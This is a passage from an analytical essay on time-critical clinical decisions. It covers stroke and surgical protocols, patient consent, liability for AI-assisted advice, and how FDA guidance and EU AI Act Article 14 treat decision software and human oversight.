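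Suppose the team is deciding when to call in the thrombectomy specialists. Let p be the chance of a blocked large artery, M the harm of failing to call for a patient who has one, and F the harm of a needless call. Calling is worthwhile if

p > F / (F + M)

With the invented values from earlier, 5 units of harm for a needless call and 100 for a missed one, the threshold is just under 5%. Someone at the meeting might object that a missed call only delays treatment, because the radiologist will find the clot anyway. If that delay does 20 units of harm, the threshold rises to 20%. This disagreement is worth an hour of discussion, and there is no time for that once the patient is in the ambulance.

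The threshold also determines what to do when the software finds nothing. At the accuracy reported for the Catalan plain-scan software, a negative result lowers an 11% chance of a blocked artery to about 2%, and the team can wait for the angiogram. A patient who can't speak or lift her arm might start at 40%, and the same negative result would still leave her chance at about 9%. The protocol should require staff to call about her whatever the software shows if the threshold is 5%, but to wait for the angiogram after a negative result if it is 20%.

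If the team settles on 5%, a simplified protocol for her might look like this:

| Moment | What staff do without further discussion | What halts or changes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambulance reports her symptoms | Clear the scanner, check her blood sugar | Very low blood sugar, which can imitate a stroke and needs treatment first |
| Plain CT scan | Prepare the clot-dissolving drug, and give it if she meets the written criteria | Bleeding in the brain, or a listed exception such as recent major surgery |
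| Software alert, or classic signs without one | Call the thrombectomy team, prepare the room | The specialist finds no blocked artery, and the team goes home |
| CT angiogram | Specialist examines the images and decides on the puncture | No clot within reach, or a known refusal of treatment |

The most important sign to check for is bleeding in the brain. Like a clot, it can take away speech and movement, but a drug that dissolves clots could make it fatal. The protocol must therefore name the person who checks the plain scan for blood before anyone gives the drug. An alert from software that looks for blocked arteries can't replace that check. If the named person sees blood, the team stops the clot protocol and treats the haemorrhage. Staff keep watching the patient after giving the drug, because it can cause bleeding. If the patient develops a sudden severe headache, vomits or becomes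 drowsy, any nurse should be able to stop the drug, if it is still running, and send the patient for another scan.

Like a machine's recommendation, such a protocol relies on judgments that other people made earlier, for patients in general. But the staff who follow it can know why each threshold is there, and can change it. They still need to think about whether the protocol fits this patient, because a list of exceptions helps only if someone recognises that a case is an exception.

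The team should also agree on when to switch the software off. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a doctor under time pressure to notice that software is failing. For example, a hospital could suspend the stroke alerts if they missed at least five of the last 20 confirmed blockages. If the alerts' true sensitivity were 90%, any given set of 20 would trigger this rule by chance about 4% of the time, compared with about 95% if sensitivity had fallen to 60%.

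### The pause before the cut

Surgical teams also decide some things in advance, but their safety pauses usually stop staff until they have met a condition, whereas the stroke protocol keeps staff moving unless they find a listed sign. Before the first incision, the team confirms aloud who the patient is, which operation they are doing and where on the body. In a gallbladder operation, the surgeon pauses again before clipping anything, to check for the critical view of safety. The difference from the stroke protocol makes sense because the woman loses brain tissue with each minute of delay, while the gallbladder patient is stable and the cut is permanent.

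A pause can become a routine in which someone asks "all agreed?" and everyone nods. It is more useful if people have to say what they see. For example, the surgeon could point to and name each structure entering the gallbladder, and the surgical assistant could say whether the tissue behind is clear. Aylmore and colleagues cite evidence that effective teams reduce anchoring and confirmation bias, but none of the studies they reviewed tested whether AI helps.

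The pause would also be a good time to use an anatomical overlay. The surgeon would name the ducts with the overlay off and then switch it on, which might add half a minute. Nobody appears to have tested this order in live surgery, and the German experiment suggests that people may abandon a correct first answer when software contradicts it. If the two labels differ, the surgeon should therefore clear more tissue or call a colleague before clipping anything, rather than choose between them.

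## Patient consent, liability and the rules for time-critical software

A pause before cutting can help a surgeon identify a duct, which is a factual question. Whether to operate on a frail man also depends on how he wants to live, so he and his surgeon could agree on every risk and still disagree about the operation.

### Why an accurate prediction does not settle the choice

Suppose a model could accurately predict how the frail man will be living in six months, both with an operation and without one. (Real surgical models usually can't predict the second, because they learn only from patients who had surgery.) With invented numbers:

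| | Living independently | Living dependently | Dead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgery | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| No surgery | 50% | 5% | 45% |

Surgery lowers the patient's risk of death by 20 percentage points. It also lowers his chance of living independently by 5 points and makes him six times as likely to survive but need daily care.

Give independent survival a value of 1, death a value of 0 and dependent survival a value of v. Surgery is then worth 0.45 + 0.30v, and no surgery is worth 0.50 + 0.05v. Surgery is better if

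0.25v > 0.05, or v > 0.2

One way to find v is to ask the man to imagine that he already depends on others, and that a cure would either restore his independence or kill him. If he would take the cure only when it had at least a 60% chance of working, his v is 0.6, and he should have the operation. If he would accept a chance as low as 10%, his v is 0.1, and he should not have the operation. Some people consider a life of dependence worse than death, so their v is negative.

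Showing only "operate" on the screen amounts to assuming that his v is above 0.2. Designing the software to minimise deaths amounts to assuming that it is 1, because all survivors are then counted equally. Either assumption could be wrong even if the probabilities are right, so more training data wouldn't correct it.

The man's answer also determines how accurate the prediction has to be. If his chances after surgery are really 40% for independence and 35% for dependence, the threshold for v rises from 0.2 to about 0.33. The decision stays the same if his v is 0.6 but reverses if it is 0.25. A surgeon who asks about his wishes first can therefore tell whether a more precise estimate is worth waiting for.

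The break-even rule gives a limit on how long that conversation can take. On a scale where death counts as 100 units of harm, operating on a man whose v is 0 does him 5 units of harm. If a quarter of patients like him have a v of 0 and the rest are well above 0.2, asking before operating prevents 1.25 units of harm on average. The conversation can therefore take up to two and a half minutes if delay does half a unit of harm per minute, or two and a half hours if it does half a unit per hour.

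### Risk estimates in the conversation

In shared decision-making, the clinician explains the options and their likely results, the patient explains what matters to them, and they choose together. A risk estimate can help with the explanation. In a pilot study of planned operations, *The value of the "Surgical Risk Preoperative Assessment System" (SURPAS)*, clinicians gave patients a handout comparing each patient's risks with the national average. All the patients who received the handout found it helpful, and most patients said they understood their risk very well after discussing it.

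But patients can feel they understand a risk without being able to say how large it is. A comparison with the national average also doesn't show whether surgery is better than the alternative. The frail man would need to know his chance of living at home again, but POTTER estimates only death and complications.

Greg Sacks and colleagues tested whether risk estimates change surgeons' choices. ECRI's *Use of a Risk Calculator Could Improve Judgment of Operative Risk* (2016) describes their experiment, in which 395 surgeons read case descriptions with data from a risk calculator and 384 read them without it. The best treatment in each case was uncertain. The calculator made surgeons' judgments of risk more accurate and less varied, but it did not change how likely they were to recommend an operation.

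This is surprising given the group's survey of 767 surgeons, who disagreed about whether to operate in the same cases. According to HealthExec, differences in how surgeons judged the risks and benefits were a major factor in their decisions. If so, correcting those judgments should have changed some recommendations. Perhaps surgeons also rate an operation as safer once they have decided to perform it.

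The corrections may also have been too small to change the recommendation. If the frail man's v is 0.6, surgery is still the better choice when it carries a 35% risk of death instead of 25% and a 20% chance of dependent survival instead of 30%. A surgeon can take a new estimate seriously and still have good reason to recommend the same thing.

Researchers in urology found a similar pattern. In *The effect of visual and numeric risk information on surgeon behavior*, they designed a visual display of risk with a panel of urologists, then tested it with written cases that included prostate cancer. A later conference abstract, *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making*, reports that the risk data made surgeons' numerical estimates less varied but did not have the same effect on their recommendations. As the title indicates, the researchers attribute this to "gist", the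 simple meaning that someone takes from a number. Two surgeons can agree that a risk is 10% while one considers it safe enough and the other considers it dangerous.

These experiments used written cases with no patient present, so they can't show whether an estimate changes what a surgeon and patient decide together. Influencing that decision is the main reason to bring an estimate into the conversation.

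Patients may also want to know that software contributed to the advice. In *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, Chappell and Teven (2023) argue that a surgeon who offers AI-assisted surgery must disclose that nobody knows exactly how the software reaches its decisions. They add that a patient may refuse AI-assisted surgery even if it is likely to give a better result, and that the surgeon should then perform the standard operation or suggest a colleague who can.

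Respecting such a refusal is clearly right, but the disclosure gives the frail man little to act on. He would be helped more by hearing how often the software's estimates have been wrong for patients his age, and whether his surgeon agrees with its estimate for him.

### When the patient cannot speak

The woman with the stroke can't discuss what she would accept, and the team can't wait until she can. Many legal systems let doctors give emergency treatment to a patient who cannot consent if waiting would risk serious harm and the doctors know of no refusal. The law presumes that she would want what most patients want, which is safest to presume for treatments that few people would refuse.

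Thrombectomy is often such a treatment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it gives her a 45% chance of independence, a 40% chance of dependent survival and a 15% risk of death, compared with 25%, 55% and 20% without it. The advantage of treatment is 0.20 − 0.15v, which is positive for every v up to 1. A treatment that raises the chance of independence without raising the risk of death is better for anyone who ranks dependent survival between death and independence, so the team doesn't need to know exactly where she ranks it.

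If the frail man arrived unconscious with an obstructed bowel, the same presumption would be much weaker, because the operation in the earlier example helps him only if his v is above 0.2. The surgeon would have more reason to spend some of the available hours finding someone who knows him. A hospital can work out in advance which emergency treatments involve this kind of trade-off.

A stroke patient who can't speak may still understand much of what is said and be able to nod or squeeze a hand. Staff can check whether the patient's answers are reliable by first asking something they already know. The ambulance crew can bring a relative or write down a telephone number, and a staff member can call during the scan without delaying treatment. The caller should ask whether the patient has ever refused such treatment, how the patient was living the week before, and what the patient would say if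 able to speak. If nobody answers before the treatment room is ready, the team should go ahead with treatment. It can still ask the patient or family about later decisions, such as whether to use a feeding tube.

### Liability for following advice and for overriding it

To win a claim of negligence, a patient generally has to show that a doctor failed to take reasonable care and that this caused an injury. In Canada, according to *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine*, courts compare the doctor with a reasonable and prudent physician in similar circumstances, taking into account specialty, training, setting and available resources. Software creates two ways to fall short:

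| | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surgeon followed it | No injury from this decision | Patient injured. Was it reasonable to rely on the software? |
| Surgeon overrode it | Patient injured. Was it reasonable to reject the advice? | No injury from this decision |

British surgeons may face claims both for relying on AI and for failing to use it. *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* states that a surgeon who uncritically accepts an implausible output breaches the duty of care. It adds that failing to use a validated tool may become negligent once experts have endorsed it and established that it is better.

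*Surgery is Thinking*, a 2026 paper, argues that courts must judge whether relying on AI was reasonable, regardless of whether the decision proved correct. This is the right principle, but patients seldom sue without an injury, so courts will mostly see cases in which the surgeon turned out to be wrong. A record that a surgeon overrode a correct warning could look damning even if the software had given 20 false warnings that month. Surgeons who fear this may follow advice they doubt.

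The same paper uses bile duct injuries as an example. Surgeons who mistake one duct for another have sometimes acted reasonably, because the anatomy can mislead anyone. The mistake could stop counting as reasonable if software that would have helped was available and a reasonable surgeon would have used it. The paper adds that surgeons might also be liable for failing to realise that software had distorted their perception.

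The second standard would be hard to meet. In the experiment by Morais and colleagues, surgeons accepted most of the wrong overlays, so a court could hardly say that any reasonable surgeon would have noticed the error. But if the surgeon noticed a disagreement and the patient was stable, cutting without first clearing more tissue would be hard to defend.

Surgeons often can't see how software produced a recommendation. Cahill, Duffourc and Gerke (2025), in *The AI-enhanced surgeon*, argue that a surgeon doesn't need to be able to explain an AI recommendation during an operation, but does need to know that the tool works as promised. They expect the law to make the use of such tools part of the standard of care if the tools show clear benefits for patients.

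The argument is partly persuasive, because doctors already use drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands. But knowing that an overlay is right 95% of the time doesn't help a surgeon recognise when it is wrong. For that, the surgeon needs to know when the overlay tends to fail, for example when an instrument covers part of the duct. The argument also depends on clear benefits, and no controlled study has shown that overlays reduce bile duct injuries, so on this argument a surgeon who operates without one today is not negligent.

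Developers and hospitals may share liability with surgeons. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* reports that surgeons generally accept final responsibility as "captain of the ship", though there is little legal precedent. A developer could be liable for testing its software badly or for failing to warn users about known limits. *Artificial Intelligence in Head and Neck Surgical Oncology*, a 2026 review, suggests that liability may shift towards developers and institutions as software acts more independently.

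Time pressure makes it harder to say how independently the software acts. If the specialist has ten seconds to respond, a program that officially only advises may in practice make the decision. It would then be fair for the hospital that arranged the work this way to bear more of the responsibility, but it is uncertain whether courts would agree.

According to the British article, surgeons should confirm that they are using a validated version of the software, compare its output with their own judgment, and record why they accepted or overrode it. They can check the version before the patient arrives and write down their reasons afterwards, so only the comparison takes time while the patient waits.

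### The American test for decision software

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check software helps determine whether the software is regulated at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion, which applies only to software that meets four criteria:

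1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG.
2. It works with medical information such as test results, symptoms and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, and does not replace or direct the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

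Viz.AI's stroke alerts and the overlays used in gallbladder surgery analyse images, so they fail the first criterion and count as devices however much time the clinician has. The rule about time therefore matters mainly for software that works from records or typed text, such as sepsis alerts, risk calculators and chatbots.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. According to the law firm Covington, some critics replied that the statute contains no such limit. On 6 January 2026, the FDA moved most of its discussion of time to the fourth criterion. It fits better there because a doctor with no time can't review the basis of a recommendation.

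Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed:

- JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* concluded that removing time and automation from the third criterion expanded the ways clinicians could use software without it counting as a device.
- Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, thought the move made no practical difference. They found one remaining reference to time in the discussion of the third criterion, and examples in which time-critical software failed both criteria.
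- National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) suggested that the remaining reference might be an oversight.
- Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* saw a possible sign that time no longer counted under the third criterion, but noted that the examples pointed the other way.
- Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* read the guidance as spreading the analysis of time across both criteria.

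On 29 January, the agency issued a corrected version. Its history note describes a "minor correction" that deleted a reference to time-critical decisions to match the earlier update, which supports the idea that the reference was an oversight. The current text (FDA, 2026) no longer uses the term "time-critical" in its discussion of the third criterion, but it still includes examples that depend on urgency, such as advice on back pain after an injury that may need immediate treatment.

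The list of device examples at the end is less clear. It includes software that raises an alarm when it detects sepsis or stroke from patient information, and software that uses a radiologist's findings to decide whether to transfer a stroke patient. The guidance says such software fails "Criterion 3 or 4" because it gives a specific output and supports a time-critical decision. This could mean that each reason counts against both criteria, or that the specific output fails Criterion 3 and the time pressure fails Criterion 4.

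One example in the list favours the second reading, because in it the FDA connects time only to independent review. Software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose fails the third criterion because its user is a patient, and it fails the fourth, which concerns independent review, because it supports time-critical decisions.

The distinction makes no difference for most developers, because software has to meet all four criteria. Under the current guidance, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth, so it did not escape regulation in January, contrary to what the JD Supra article suggests. However, the guidance is not legally binding, and a developer could still argue that a doctor can review a very simple score within seconds.

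Software classified as a device can still be sold, but the developer generally has to satisfy the FDA first, so the agency examines some of the evidence that a hurried clinician can't. This fits the view of Cahill and colleagues that surgeons need assurance that a tool works more than an explanation of how it works. But the FDA reviews the product in general and can't check whether a recommendation suits the patient being treated.

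Covington points out that the FDA still hasn't defined "time critical". One of the agency's examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against it, but would regulate the same software if it predicted events in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that it is unclear at what point between these two cases regulation begins.

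It would make more sense to judge urgency by comparing the time a clinician needs to review the software's recommendation with the time the patient can safely wait. How far ahead the software predicts is a poor guide. A doctor who learns that a patient may have a heart attack within 24 hours might have half an hour to check the estimate, while a surgeon who looks up the 30-day risk for a bleeding patient may have to decide within a minute or two.

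The January guidance also relaxed the rules on software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to regulate such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, but it does not explain how to judge what is appropriate. Either option could be appropriate for the frail man, depending on v, so software that recommended only surgery to his surgeon should not qualify.

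The rules for newer software may change again. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The FDA paper proposes rating risk by how far the software acts on its own and how serious an error would be, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A risk score would rank lower than a strongly worded instruction to act. The rating does not separately include the time a clinician has to respond, although that time affects how likely the clinician is to catch an error. The paper sets no requirements, and Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that formal guidance is still to come.

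### Human oversight in the European Union

In the United States, software can avoid device regulation partly because a clinician can review its advice. In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of software that the Act already classes as high-risk.

Developers must design such software so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

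Awareness alone is probably weak protection. In the randomised trial of chatbot advice described earlier, errors misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article has no such rule for medical software, and two separate checks would often take too long in an emergency.

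The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, including software that sorts emergency calls or triages emergency patients. For AI in products that already need outside certification under other EU laws, as many medical devices do, they will apply from 2 August 2028. European hospitals will use much of this software for another year or two before Article 14 applies to it, although the existing rules for medical devices still apply.

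### A right to override without time to use it

Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets clinicians reject software's advice but sets no minimum time for considering it. Suppose software recommends sending a stroke patient to another hospital. The specialist needs three minutes to examine the scan, but the ambulance leaves in one. The specialist can override the recommendation, but would be guessing without time to finish examining the scan.

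Letting specialists override the software by guessing can be worse than allowing no override. As in the earlier checking example, a specialist who catches few errors may do more harm by overturning correct answers than good by fixing wrong ones. If hurried specialists perform like that, the right to override harms patients on average, even though it appears to protect them.

A clinician's right to overrule the software is more useful when it can still be used after the first step. An ambulance can leave at once while a specialist reads the scan, and turn back if the software was wrong. An arterial puncture or an incision can't be undone, so the review has to come first.

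Regulators could require developers to measure how long typical users need to review a recommendation, and require hospitals to show that staff have that much time before any irreversible step. The FDA already says that developers may sometimes need usability tests to show that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. Those tests would be more informative if they included deliberate errors and gave clinicians only as much time as they have at work.

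A patient's right to refuse also depends on having time to decide. If the frail man's surgeon recommends operating and has a theatre booked for ten minutes later, the patient can still say no. But he may need longer to decide whether he would accept living in a nursing home, so the hospital should move the booking unless his condition requires that deadline.
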